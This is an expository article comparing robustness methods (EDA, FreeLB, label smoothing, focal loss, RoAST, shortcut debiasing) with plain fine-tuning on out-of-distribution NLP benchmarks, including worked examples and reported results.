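# Robustness methods versus plain fine-tuning on out-of-distribution benchmarks for language understanding

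## What is being compared, and how a gain is measured

A language model trained on one dataset usually does worse on another dataset for the same task. Robustness methods are changes to the data, the loss function or the training procedure that aim to narrow this gap. The alternative is plain fine-tuning, which trains all the weights of a pretrained model on the task data without any of these changes.

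A typical user has a publicly available pretrained model and one labelled dataset, say 30,000 product reviews marked positive, negative or neutral. The finished classifier will also have to handle tweets and film reviews, for which no labels exist, so the user must decide whether a robustness method is worth the trouble. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the BOSS benchmark suite, reports how T5-large, a model with roughly 740 million weights, performed after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews with these three labels. Blind guessing would get about a third right. The model's accuracy was 90.9% on other Amazon reviews, 75.2% on sentences from film reviews, 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, a collection of sentences that its makers picked or wrote to be hard.

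### Plain fine-tuning

A developer first pretrains a neural network on a very large body of unlabelled text, typically by training it to predict missing or upcoming words. The resulting weights contain much general information about language. Fine-tuning continues the training from those weights on labelled examples of one task. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) describes the common recipe for question answering, which is to add a small output layer that marks where the answer is in the passage and then update every parameter of the model.

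Let the labelled data be *n* pairs of a text $x_i$ and its correct label $y_i$, and let $f_\theta$ be the model with weights $\theta$. Plain fine-tuning looks for the weights that make the average loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For classification, the loss $\ell$ is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Papers also call this procedure vanilla fine-tuning or empirical risk minimization (ERM). In statistics, "risk" means expected loss over a whole distribution, and "empirical" means that the average over the sample replaces it. That average weights every example equally and includes no text from outside the sample.

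### One training source, unseen test sources

In-distribution (ID) test data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) test data come from a different one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a test as OOD whenever its distribution, $P_{test}$, differs from the training distribution, $P_{train}$. The definition sets no minimum difference, so a dataset can be OOD without being difficult. The T5-large model that did badly on tweets scored 92.7% on IMDb film reviews, higher than its score on Amazon reviews, the source of its training data. IMDb is easier because it has only two labels, but few people would call this score a failure to generalize. A benchmark with many such test sets will make every training method look robust.

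"Out of distribution" here also means unlike the fine-tuning data. The pretraining data may well have included tweets and film reviews, and outsiders cannot check this when developers do not disclose the pretraining text.

The reviews-and-tweets problem is a case of single-source generalization, which means training on one dataset and testing on unseen ones. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of OOD tests for eight language tasks, uses this setting and allows developers no data from the test sources, labelled or unlabelled. Two related problems are easier because the developer knows more.

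- With several labelled domains, for instance books, kitchen goods and electronics, a training method can check which cues predict the label in all of them and discount the rest. Much of the work on "domain generalization" assumes data of this kind.
- With unlabelled text from the target, say a pile of raw tweets, a method can at least adjust to the vocabulary and style of tweets. The usual name for this is domain adaptation.

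Good results in either setting do not show how a method performs with a single source. However, a dataset that spans several categories can count as one source or many, depending on whether the training method uses the category labels. The Amazon set in BOSS, for example, covers 29 product categories, and MNLI draws on ten genres. MNLI is a standard dataset for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

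### Kinds of shift

A shift is any difference between the training and test distributions. The simplest kind is a change of topic or source. For example, a classifier trained on reviews of kitchen goods, with sentences like "The lid cracked within a week", might be tested on a film review that says "the second act drags". *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) reports that reading comprehension models trained on Wikipedia generalize poorly to newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

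A sentence's style can change while its topic and meaning stay the same. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests for language models, includes 9,592 sentiment sentences in altered styles. Some were made by swapping single words, such as changing "I do recommend it" to "I doth recommend it", which should keep the same label. Others were made by paraphrasing the whole sentence.

Label proportions can shift too. If 80% of the training reviews are positive, a classifier that has learned this base rate will tend to label an uninformative sentence such as "It arrived on Tuesday" as positive. For the same sentence in an inbox of complaints, that prediction is usually wrong. Topic and style shifts alter the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, while this shift alters the distribution of labels, $P(y)$. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, also distinguish concept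 shift, where the relation between input and label changes, as when "wicked" is an insult in one community and praise in another.

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Kumar and Mishra list two well-known shortcuts in NLI: negation words such as "never", which go with contradiction, and heavy word overlap between premise and hypothesis. A model that treats overlap as a sign of entailment will wrongly predict that "The editor thanked the author" entails "The author thanked the editor", because the two sentences contain the same words.

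Plain fine-tuning picks up such features because they reduce the training loss as long as they predict the labels in the training data. Suppose 90 of 100 training pairs with a negation word are contradictions, and the model has no other information to use. If it spreads its probability evenly over the three labels, its average cross-entropy loss is 1.10. If it instead puts 0.9 on contradiction and 0.05 on each other label, the average falls to 0.39, even though the loss on each of the ten exceptions rises to 3.0. On a new dataset where only a third of the negated pairs are contradictions, those same probabilities give an average loss of 2.03, nearly twice what the model would get by ignoring the word.

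People can also write test examples to make models fail. For ANLI, an NLI dataset in BOSS, human adversaries wrote the hypotheses with a model in the loop. A similar example for sentiment would be "I'd recommend this kettle to anyone who enjoys cold tea." Yuan and colleagues instead used automated attacks on existing toxic comments to build a test set called AdvCivil. Adversarial text often works by removing a shortcut, so this kind of shift overlaps with the previous one. Several differences can also occur together, since real tweets may differ from product reviews in topic, style and label proportions.

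A model with a good OOD score may still rely on shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) split the validation questions of SQuAD, a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia passages, into those that a known shortcut solves and those that it does not. They measured reliance on the shortcut by the relative fall in accuracy between the two parts. For RoBERTa-large, a widely used pretrained model, the fall averaged about 3% after training on SQuAD. It was 15% or 16% after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA, which researchers often use as OOD tests for SQuAD models. Those datasets evidently contain the same kinds of shortcut, so a model may use shortcuts to score well on them.

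### Three measures of a gain

The simplest measure is the change in OOD accuracy. If $f$ is the plainly fine-tuned model and $f'$ the same model trained with a robustness method, the gain is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{OOD}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{OOD}(f)$$

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call this "relative robustness", which is a confusing name because the measure is a simple difference.

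The relative drop compares a model with itself. It is the share of ID accuracy that disappears on OOD data:

$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{ID}(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{OOD}(f)}{\mathrm{acc}_{ID}(f)}$$

A smaller drop from ID to OOD score counts as better, but a weak model can have a small drop because its ID score is already low. For example, a classifier that guesses at random on balanced data has no drop. In GLUE-X, the pretrained model ELECTRA-base averages 67.8 on the OOD tests and T5-small averages 65.4. But ELECTRA-base falls 21.1% from its ID score and T5-small only 18.6%, so Yang and colleagues rank T5-small fifth for robustness and ELECTRA-base fifteenth.

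Effective robustness tries to take ID accuracy out of the comparison. Taori and colleagues had noticed, across many image classifiers, that accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on a shifted one very well. A method that lifts both may simply have produced a better ordinary model. They therefore fit a trend line $\beta$ to models without any robustness method and count only what lies above it:

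$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{OOD}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{ID}(f)\big)$$

The line is straight after a logit transform, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with the logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Awadalla and colleagues applied the measure to language by testing more than 350 question-answering models, with SQuAD as the ID test and 15 other datasets as OOD tests. They fitted the trend to fully fine-tuned models.

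A made-up example shows how much the measures can disagree. Suppose that, among ordinary models, the odds of a correct OOD answer are 1.5 times the square root of the ID odds, which is a line with slope one half on the logit scale. A model with 80% ID accuracy has odds of 4, so the trend predicts OOD odds of 3, or 75% accuracy. Methods A and B start from the same pretrained model as the plain fine-tuned version.

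| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Change in OOD accuracy | Relative drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.0 | 80.2 | | 8.9% | 0 |
| Method A | 90.0 | 81.8 | +1.6 | 9.1% | 0 |
| Method B | 80.0 | 75.0 | −5.2 | 6.3% | 0 |

A has the higher OOD accuracy, but B has the smaller relative drop, and A's drop is slightly larger than that of plain fine-tuning. They tie on effective robustness because both fall exactly on the trend, which makes A a somewhat better ordinary model and B a worse one. If B's OOD accuracy were 78 and nothing else changed, its effective robustness would be +3 and its relative drop would fall to 2.5%. B would then lead on two of the three measures while still being less accurate than plain fine-tuning on both in-distribution and OOD data.

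Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained image classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test of small changes between video frames, but their accuracy under that shift was on average 8.5 points lower than without adversarial training. They concluded that a useful method must improve both effective robustness and accuracy under shift. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) also separates effective robustness from absolute OOD accuracy and calls for both.

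Measuring effective robustness also requires a consistent trend between ID and OOD accuracy, which language tasks don't always show. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training time, the amount of data and the number of trainable weights, and plotted ID against OOD scores. The plots were straight lines for sentiment analysis and a bent line for question answering. For NLI they were mostly V-shaped, with OOD accuracy first falling and then rising as ID accuracy improved. In toxicity detection, scores on AdvCivil fell throughout as scores on ordinary toxic-comment data rose. Where the curve bends, the "expected" OOD accuracy depends on which models were used to fit it. The choice of ID test set also matters when models have been trained on different data, a problem that *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses for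 image classifiers.

For the person with the product reviews, the decision should rest on the change in OOD accuracy, alongside any loss of ID accuracy. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a method does anything that a better ordinary model would not. The relative drop alone is a poor guide for either person.

Researchers give three competing answers to the practical question. Some argue that robustness methods help when the user chooses one to suit the expected shift. Others would focus on a stronger pretrained model or on better and more varied data, which they expect to raise OOD accuracy more than any robustness method. A third group thinks fine-tuning itself is the problem and would adapt the pretrained model differently, for example by putting task examples in the prompt without changing the weights.

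## Augmentation, adversarial training and loss changes: how they work and what was claimed

Developers with one labelled dataset often know that future text will differ from it, but not how. Some robustness methods suit this situation because they need no text from the target distribution, no list of shortcuts and no annotation beyond the existing labels. Their inventors had plausible reasons to expect better generalization, but much of their evidence came from ordinary in-distribution tests, and some came from image recognition. Yuan and colleagues later tested five established methods on BOSS and found slight out-of-distribution gains in some cases, but no significant improvement over plain fine-tuning.

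### Editing the training text

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps the original labels. Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, short for "easy data augmentation", proposed four edits that a few lines of code can make. For each new copy, the program picks one of them at random:

- Synonym replacement exchanges *n* words for synonyms from WordNet, an electronic thesaurus.
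- Random insertion puts a synonym of one of the sentence's words at a random position, and does this *n* times.
- Random swap exchanges the positions of two words, also *n* times.
- Random deletion removes each word with probability *p*.

Longer sentences get more edits. For a sentence of $l$ words, the number of replacements, insertions or swaps is $n = \alpha l$, and each word is deleted with probability $p = \alpha$. Wei and Zou found that $\alpha = 0.1$ worked well in general, which gives $n = 2$ for a 20-word sentence.

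The table applies the edits to the film review line that Wei and Zou use as an example and to an invented NLI pair. The pair's premise is "The nurse did not call the doctor or the porter", and the edits change only the hypothesis.

| Edit | Film review | NLI hypothesis | Correct NLI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life. | The nurse did not call the doctor. | Entailment |
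| Synonym replacement | A lamentable, superior human comedy played out on the backward road of life. | The nanny did not call the doctor. | Neither |
| Random insertion | A sad, superior human comedy played out on funniness the back roads of life. | The nurse did not call the physician doctor. | Entailment |
| Random swap | A sad, superior human comedy played out on roads back the of life. | The doctor did not call the nurse. | Neither |
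| Random deletion | A sad, superior human out on the roads of life. | The nurse did call the doctor. | Contradiction |

The film review keeps the word "superior" in every version, and most readers would still call it favourable. An NLI label, however, depends on how the words relate to each other. Three of the four edits make "entailment" wrong, but the augmented dataset keeps that label. The swapped pair is especially harmful because it teaches the model the word-overlap shortcut. With $p = 0.1$, deletion also removes "not" from one in ten of the copies it produces.

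EDA assumes that test text will differ from training text in wording and noise, and that these differences do not change the label. Wei and Zou checked the second assumption on a dataset of product pros and cons. They trained a network without augmentation, fed it original and edited sentences, and plotted its internal representations. The edited sentences lay close to their originals. This is weak evidence, because a network that is insensitive to word order would produce the same plot even where an edit had reversed the meaning.

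Their accuracy results cover five single-text classification tasks, including sentiment, subjectivity and question type. With 500 training examples, EDA raised average accuracy across the tasks and two types of network, one recurrent and one convolutional, from 76.9% to 79.9%. With the full datasets, the gain was only 0.8 points, from 87.8% to 88.6%. Training on half the data with EDA gave about the same accuracy as training on all of it without EDA.

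Neither network was a pretrained language model, and the test sentences came from the same datasets as the training sentences. Wei and Zou acknowledged the first limitation. They cited a study in which EDA produced a negligible improvement in ULMFiT, an early pretrained model, and they expected a similar result with BERT because pretraining already exposes a model to many ways of wording the same thing.

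Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *AEDA*, objected that EDA's random deletion loses information and so misleads the network. AEDA inserts only punctuation marks and keeps every word in its original order. They reported higher accuracy than with EDA on all five of their text-classification datasets. However, inserting punctuation produces less variety, and it has little to do with the differences between domains such as product reviews and tweets.

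### Perturbing the word embeddings

Adversarial training looks for the small change to an input that hurts the model most and then trains the model on the changed input. With text, it is hard to find word substitutions that certainly preserve the label. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, avoid the problem by leaving the words alone and changing the numbers that represent them. A language model first converts each word or word piece into a vector, called its embedding. Let $X$ be the embeddings of a text and $\delta$ a perturbation that adds a little to each number. Standard adversarial training then solves a min-max problem:

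$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss within distance $\epsilon$ of the original text, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The procedure assumes that the correct label stays the same within that distance. A perturbed embedding may not correspond to any real word.

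For example, suppose a linear classifier with two classes gives the correct class a score of $w \cdot x$ and has a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-w \cdot x})$. The most harmful perturbation of length $\epsilon$ lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|$. If the score is 2, $\|w\|$ is 4 and $\epsilon$ is 0.25, the score drops to 1 and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31. Training therefore favours weights that give a high score without making it very sensitive to small changes in the input.

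A deep network has no such formula for the worst perturbation. The usual approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves $\delta$ a short way in the direction that increases the loss, pulls it back if it has gone beyond $\epsilon$, and repeats this *K* times. Each step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, and PGD then updates the weights using only the final perturbation. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the backward pass for $\delta$ also yields the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. With *K* = 3, FreeLB works as follows:

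1. Start from a random perturbation $\delta_0$. Compute the loss at $X+\delta_0$, store a third of the weight gradient, and move uphill to $\delta_1$.
2. Compute the loss at $X+\delta_1$, add a third of its weight gradient to the store, and move uphill to $\delta_2$.
3. Do the same at $X+\delta_2$, then update the weights once with the accumulated gradient.

With learning rate $\tau$, the update is

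$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)$$

Zhu and colleagues compare this to training on a batch *K* times as large. RoBERTa uses dropout during fine-tuning, which switches off random parts of the network, so each step normally attacks a slightly different network. Keeping the same parts off for all *K* steps raised median accuracy on RTE, a small NLI dataset, from 87.1% to 88.1%.

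FreeLB's main results are on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. BERT-base's overall test score rose from 78.3 to 79.4. RoBERTa-large's rose from 88.5 to 88.8, with an ensemble of seven FreeLB models for each task. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, RoBERTa-large improved from 64.4% to 65.4%. The gain on CommonsenseQA depends on the baseline. FreeLB scored 78.8% on the development set, against 77.6% in Zhu and colleagues' own run of plain fine-tuning, but RoBERTa's developers had reported 78.4%. On the test set, FreeLB scored 72.2% and plain fine-tuning 72.1%. Even small gains were notable at the time, because adversarial training of image classifiers usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

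FreeLB was not written as a study of distribution shift, but two of its GLUE results bear on it. MNLI has a "matched" test set, from the same genres as the training data, and a "mismatched" one from other genres. With FreeLB, BERT-base gained 1.1 points on the matched set (84.6 to 85.7) and 1.2 on the mismatched one (83.4 to 84.6). These similar gains suggest that the model became somewhat better overall but not especially resistant to a change of genre. The results are more encouraging on GLUE's diagnostic set, which tests particular linguistic phenomena with sentences from several domains. BERT-base's score rose from 34.2 to 36.9 and RoBERTa's from 48.7 to 50.1.

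Zhu and colleagues also measured how much a bounded perturbation could raise the loss on development examples that all the models classified correctly. On RTE the median worst-case increase was 0.00051 after plain fine-tuning, 0.00047 after PGD and 0.00030 after FreeLB, so FreeLB flattens the loss around texts like those in the training set. To explain why this should help on new texts, they cite a theorem that a classifier invariant to *T* transformations may have a generalization error up to $\sqrt{T}$ times smaller. But the theorem applies to new examples from the training distribution. It gives no reason to expect a gain when a model trained on product reviews is tested on tweets, which differ from reviews by more than a small change in the embeddings.

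### Changing the loss

The ordinary loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct label approaches 1, so training can push a model towards extreme confidence. Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) to restrain this. It moves a little of the target probability from the correct label to all the labels equally. If there are $C$ labels, $y_k$ is 1 for the correct one and 0 for the rest, and $s$ sets the amount of smoothing, the new target and loss are

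$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-s)\,y_k + \frac{s}{C}, \qquad \ell_{LS} = -\sum_{k=1}^{C}\tilde{y}_k \ln p_k$$

With three labels and $s = 0.1$, the targets are 0.933 for the correct label and 0.033 for each of the others.

Focal loss came from object detection. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, had a detector that examined about 100,000 candidate locations per image, nearly all of them background. Each easy background location added only a small loss, but together they swamped the few locations that contained objects. Focal loss multiplies the ordinary loss by a factor that shrinks as the probability $p$ of the correct label grows:

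$$\ell_{FL} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the ordinary loss, and Lin and colleagues got their best results with $\gamma = 2$. The next table compares the losses on an easy example, where the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9, and a hard one, where it assigns 0.1. The two wrong labels share the remaining probability equally.

| Loss | Easy example | Hard example | Hard divided by easy |
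|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.105 | 2.303 | 22 |
| Label smoothing, $s = 0.1$ | 0.298 | 2.202 | 7 |
| Focal, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.00105 | 1.865 | 1,770 |

Label smoothing penalizes excessive confidence. If the model raises the correct label's probability on the easy example from 0.90 to 0.99, the ordinary loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010, but the smoothed loss rises from 0.298 to 0.363. Focal loss reduces the easy example's loss a hundredfold but keeps most of the hard example's loss.

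The reported benefits of label smoothing are mostly in-distribution. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) collects earlier results in which smoothing cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, from 23.1% to 22.8% and raised a translation-quality score from 25.3 to 25.8. In the paper's own image experiments, smoothing barely changed accuracy, and one ImageNet model scored 80.9% with and without it.

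Its effect on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was much larger. On CIFAR-100, another image dataset, smoothing cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.150 to 0.024. Müller and colleagues got a similar gap, 0.021, by rescaling the outputs of a model trained without smoothing.

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found that label smoothing helped calibrate BERT and RoBERTa on OOD data for NLI, paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning. *Calibration Meets Explanation* (2022) reports that smoothing increased calibration error on ID data in most cases, often by a lot. These findings are compatible because a model may be overconfident on unfamiliar text but have about the right confidence on familiar text, where lowering it would make calibration worse.

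Better calibration would help a user decide which tweets to send to a human reader, but it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. If the model wrongly labels a complaint as positive, lowering its confidence from 95% to 70% leaves the label wrong. Work on label smoothing continues, for example in *Label Smoothing++* (2025).

Focal loss has a more direct connection to shortcuts. The weight of each example depends only on how well the model currently handles it, so nobody has to annotate its subgroup or the shortcut it contains. If a shortcut makes most training examples easy, the exceptions are hard, and focal loss gives them more influence. However, Lin and colleagues designed it for imbalance between classes and tested it only on images. On COCO, a standard detection dataset, it raised average precision to 34.0, from 31.1 with an ordinary loss that weighted the classes.

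In the earlier example of 100 negated NLI pairs, 90 of them contradictions, when the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9, the ten exceptions account for 76% of the ordinary loss and more than 99% of the focal loss. But if the model has no information except the negation word, the ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9, and the focal loss is lowest at about 0.68. In both cases the model predicts contradiction for all 100 pairs. Focal loss can correct the exceptions only if the texts contain another feature that distinguishes them and that the model can learn.

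Examples can also be hard because their labels are wrong. Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of outliers. Combining focal loss with EDA on an NLI dataset would be risky, because pairs whose labels EDA's edits had made wrong would get some of the largest weights.

### RoAST and the average over five measures

In *RoAST*, Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023) combined adversarial perturbation with a restriction on which weights can change. They worried that the higher initial loss in adversarial training leads to larger updates, which erase useful knowledge from pretraining. The method therefore depends on the pretrained weights already containing much of what the model needs for unfamiliar text.

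RoAST makes a single adversarial step in the embeddings to get a perturbed text $\tilde{x}$ from each training text $x$. Its training loss is

$$\ell(x,y) + \ell(\tilde{x},y) + \lambda\, D(x,\tilde{x})$$

where $D$ measures how far the model's predictions for the two versions differ. During each pass through the data, the program adds up the squared gradients of every weight as a measure of its importance for the task. It ranks the weights and gives the important ones a higher probability of changing in the next pass. A random draw then decides which weights to update. In one variant, the program divides each gradient by the weight's probability, so that a weight with a probability of 0.25 changes in about a quarter of the passes but with four times the gradient. This keeps the average update unbiased.

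Kim and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and on MNLI. They claimed that RoAST gave average relative improvements over plain fine-tuning of 18.39% for sentiment and 7.63% for entailment. For each of five measures, they computed how much of the gap between plain fine-tuning and a perfect score RoAST had closed, then averaged the five percentages, so these figures are not gains in accuracy. The shares in this table, calculated from the published scores, reproduce both averages to within rounding.

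| Measure | Sentiment, plain → RoAST | Share of gap closed | Entailment, plain → RoAST | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 96.29 → 96.87 | 15.6% | 89.97 → 90.64 | 6.7% |
| Accuracy under distribution shift | 91.79 → 92.38 | 7.2% | 64.31 → 63.95 | −1.0% |
| Accuracy on adversarial text | 66.30 → 72.57 | 18.6% | 48.60 → 51.33 | 5.3% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 7.11 → 5.45 | 23.3% | 12.64 → 11.02 | 12.8% |
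| Detection of unrelated text | 86.72 → 90.37 | 27.5% | 92.09 → 93.25 | 14.7% |

Distribution shift contributed least to both averages. On sentiment, RoAST beat plain fine-tuning on all five datasets, with gains from 0.3 points on edited IMDb reviews to 1.0 on lines of poetry. The overall gain of 0.59 points was several times the variation between training runs, which was about 0.13 points. On entailment, accuracy fell by 0.36 points, less than the run-to-run variation of about 0.5. RoAST did better on three of the seven datasets and worse on four.

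Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with five more pretrained models. RoAST improved the five-measure average for every one of them on both tasks. The distribution-shift scores alone are much less regular:

| Pretrained model | Sentiment, plain → RoAST | Change | Entailment, plain → RoAST | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 89.30 → 88.87 | −0.43 | 60.20 → 60.38 | +0.18 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.79 → 92.38 | +0.59 | 64.31 → 63.95 | −0.36 |
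| ALBERT-xxlarge | 88.63 → 92.33 | +3.70 | 64.94 → 66.57 | +1.63 |
| XLNet-large | 90.80 → 90.61 | −0.19 | 63.74 → 63.69 | −0.05 |
| ELECTRA-large | 91.62 → 91.75 | +0.13 | 66.20 → 64.80 | −1.40 |
| DeBERTa-large | 90.95 → 92.31 | +1.36 | 65.01 → 66.07 | +1.06 |

Seven of the twelve changes are gains, and ALBERT and DeBERTa improve on both tasks. The mean change is +0.86 points for sentiment, mostly due to ALBERT, and +0.18 for entailment. In a further sentiment test with GPT2-large, RoAST improved the five-measure average by 5.07% but lowered accuracy under distribution shift from 84.3% to 81.9%.

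Kim and colleagues count DynaSent and ANLI as adversarial text, while BOSS uses both as OOD tests. RoAST gained 1.6 points on each of the two DynaSent rounds. On the three ANLI rounds, it gained 3.2 points, lost 0.7 and lost 1.6. The largest contribution to the sentiment result came from sentences that an automated attack had altered to fool a plainly fine-tuned RoBERTa. RoAST scored 61.2% on these, compared with 45.9% for plain fine-tuning. This dataset accounts for about half of the average adversarial gain, and the way it was built puts the baseline at a disadvantage.

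A method can also improve resistance to attacks without improving accuracy under distribution shift. Kim and colleagues tested FreeLB++, a variant of FreeLB that takes ten adversarial steps and drops the limit on their total size. For sentiment, it raised accuracy on adversarial text from 66.3% to 72.5%, almost the same as RoAST, but its accuracy under distribution shift was 91.79%, the same as with plain fine-tuning.

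The same experiments tested EDA and FreeLB on several OOD datasets with a strong pretrained model, which their own papers had not done. FreeLB beat plain fine-tuning by 0.15 points on sentiment and 0.63 on entailment. A method that randomly drops input words, much like EDA's deletion, scored below plain fine-tuning by 1.8 points on sentiment and 1.1 on entailment. In the main comparison, only five of the 13 methods beat plain fine-tuning under distribution shift on sentiment, and only three did on entailment. The best method on entailment, at 65.04%, penalized the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights and used no augmentation or adversarial step.

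## Methods aimed at a known shortcut or a known group

Some developers know something specific about the coming shift. For example, they may know that word overlap misleads NLI models, or that a toxicity classifier makes most of its mistakes on comments about certain religious groups. Methods that use such knowledge have the largest reported gains of all robustness methods, including 8 points on a test of the word-overlap shortcut and 14 points in a toxicity classifier's accuracy on its worst group. In most of these experiments, however, the researchers chose a test that matched the knowledge they had built into the method.

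### A test of the word-overlap shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to catch NLI models that rely on word overlap. Every word of each hypothesis also occurs in its premise, but only half of the premises entail their hypotheses. HANS covers three forms of the shortcut, which these invented pairs illustrate:

| Form of overlap | Entailment | No entailment |
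|---|---|---|
| The same words in any order | The porter was paid by the nurse. → The nurse paid the porter. | The nurses called the porter. → The porter called the nurses. |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | Tired nurses called the porter. → Nurses called the porter. | The nurse near the porter laughed. → The porter laughed. |
| A complete clause or phrase of the premise | The nurse knew that the porter slept. → The porter slept. | If the porter slept, the nurse left. → The porter slept. |

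McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs from each of 30 templates. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, reached 84.1% on MNLI's test set but labelled most HANS pairs as entailment. It misclassified every pair with a swapped subject and object. The training data partly explain this, since 2,158 MNLI pairs with complete word overlap support the shortcut and only 261 contradict it. The test is hard for people too, but crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailment pairs (75%) and non-entailment pairs (77%).

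The simplest remedy is to add training examples that contradict the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, about 8% of MNLI's size. BERT then did very well on HANS and scored 84.4% on MNLI. It also improved on a separate set of overlap examples with comparatives, with large gains on the short sentences and modest gains on the long ones.

The improvement did not extend to every type of sentence left out of the added data. When entailed passives were left out, BERT got 0% of them right, probably because every passive in the added data was a case of non-entailment. A developer who can write examples in the format of the test can therefore nearly solve HANS without teaching the model to handle word order in general.

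### Training alongside a model of the shortcut

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) assumes that the developer can describe the shortcut but has no examples from the test distribution. Its method, a debiasing ensemble, first trains a weak model that can use only the shortcut. For HANS, the weak model was a linear classifier whose inputs included the percentage of hypothesis words found in the premise and whether the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise. The main model then trains in combination with the weak model, whose weights stay fixed, and is used alone at test time.

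The simplest combination is a product of experts. If $p_k$ is the main model's probability for label $k$ and $b_k$ is the shortcut model's, the combined probability is

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\ln p + \ln b)$$

Training minimizes $-\ln \hat p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. Suppose that, for a pair with complete overlap, the shortcut model gives entailment a probability of 0.8 and each other label 0.1. The main model has learned nothing yet, so it gives each label a probability of one third. The table compares a training pair on which the shortcut works with one on which it fails. The last two rows give the size of the gradient with respect to the main model's score for the correct label, which measures how strongly training raises that score.

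| | Shortcut works | Shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | The nurse and the porter called the doctor. | The editor thanked the author. |
| Hypothesis | The nurse called the doctor. | The author thanked the editor. |
| Correct label | Entailment | Neither |
| Combined probability of the correct label | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Loss, plain fine-tuning | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Loss, product of experts | 0.22 | 2.30 |
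| Gradient, plain fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gradient, product of experts | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Plain fine-tuning gives the two pairs equal influence, while the product of experts gives the second pair 4.5 times as much influence as the first. The second pair also influences training for longer, because the combined probability of its correct label is only 0.67 even when the main model gives that label a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. On the first pair, learning the overlap cue would do little to reduce the loss, because the weak model already uses that cue.

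Clark and colleagues derive the formula from Bayes' rule. It is exact if the labels are equally common and the shortcut is independent of everything else in the text once the label is known. The second condition often fails. In one synthetic experiment, they inserted a misleading token and a second token that showed whether the first was reliable. The main model learned to cancel the weak model's output when the first token was unreliable. As a result, at test time it gave the label indicated by the first token an average probability of only 22.5%, compared with about 33% for an unbiased model.

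They therefore tried a version in which the main model also learns how far to trust the shortcut on each example:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\ln p + g(x)\ln b\big)$$

This fixed the synthetic case, but on real data $g(x)$ tended towards zero, which switches off the weak model and reduces the method to plain fine-tuning. Adding a penalty to the loss prevented that, but Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength on the test data because they had no suitable development set. They acknowledge that this is an important caveat.

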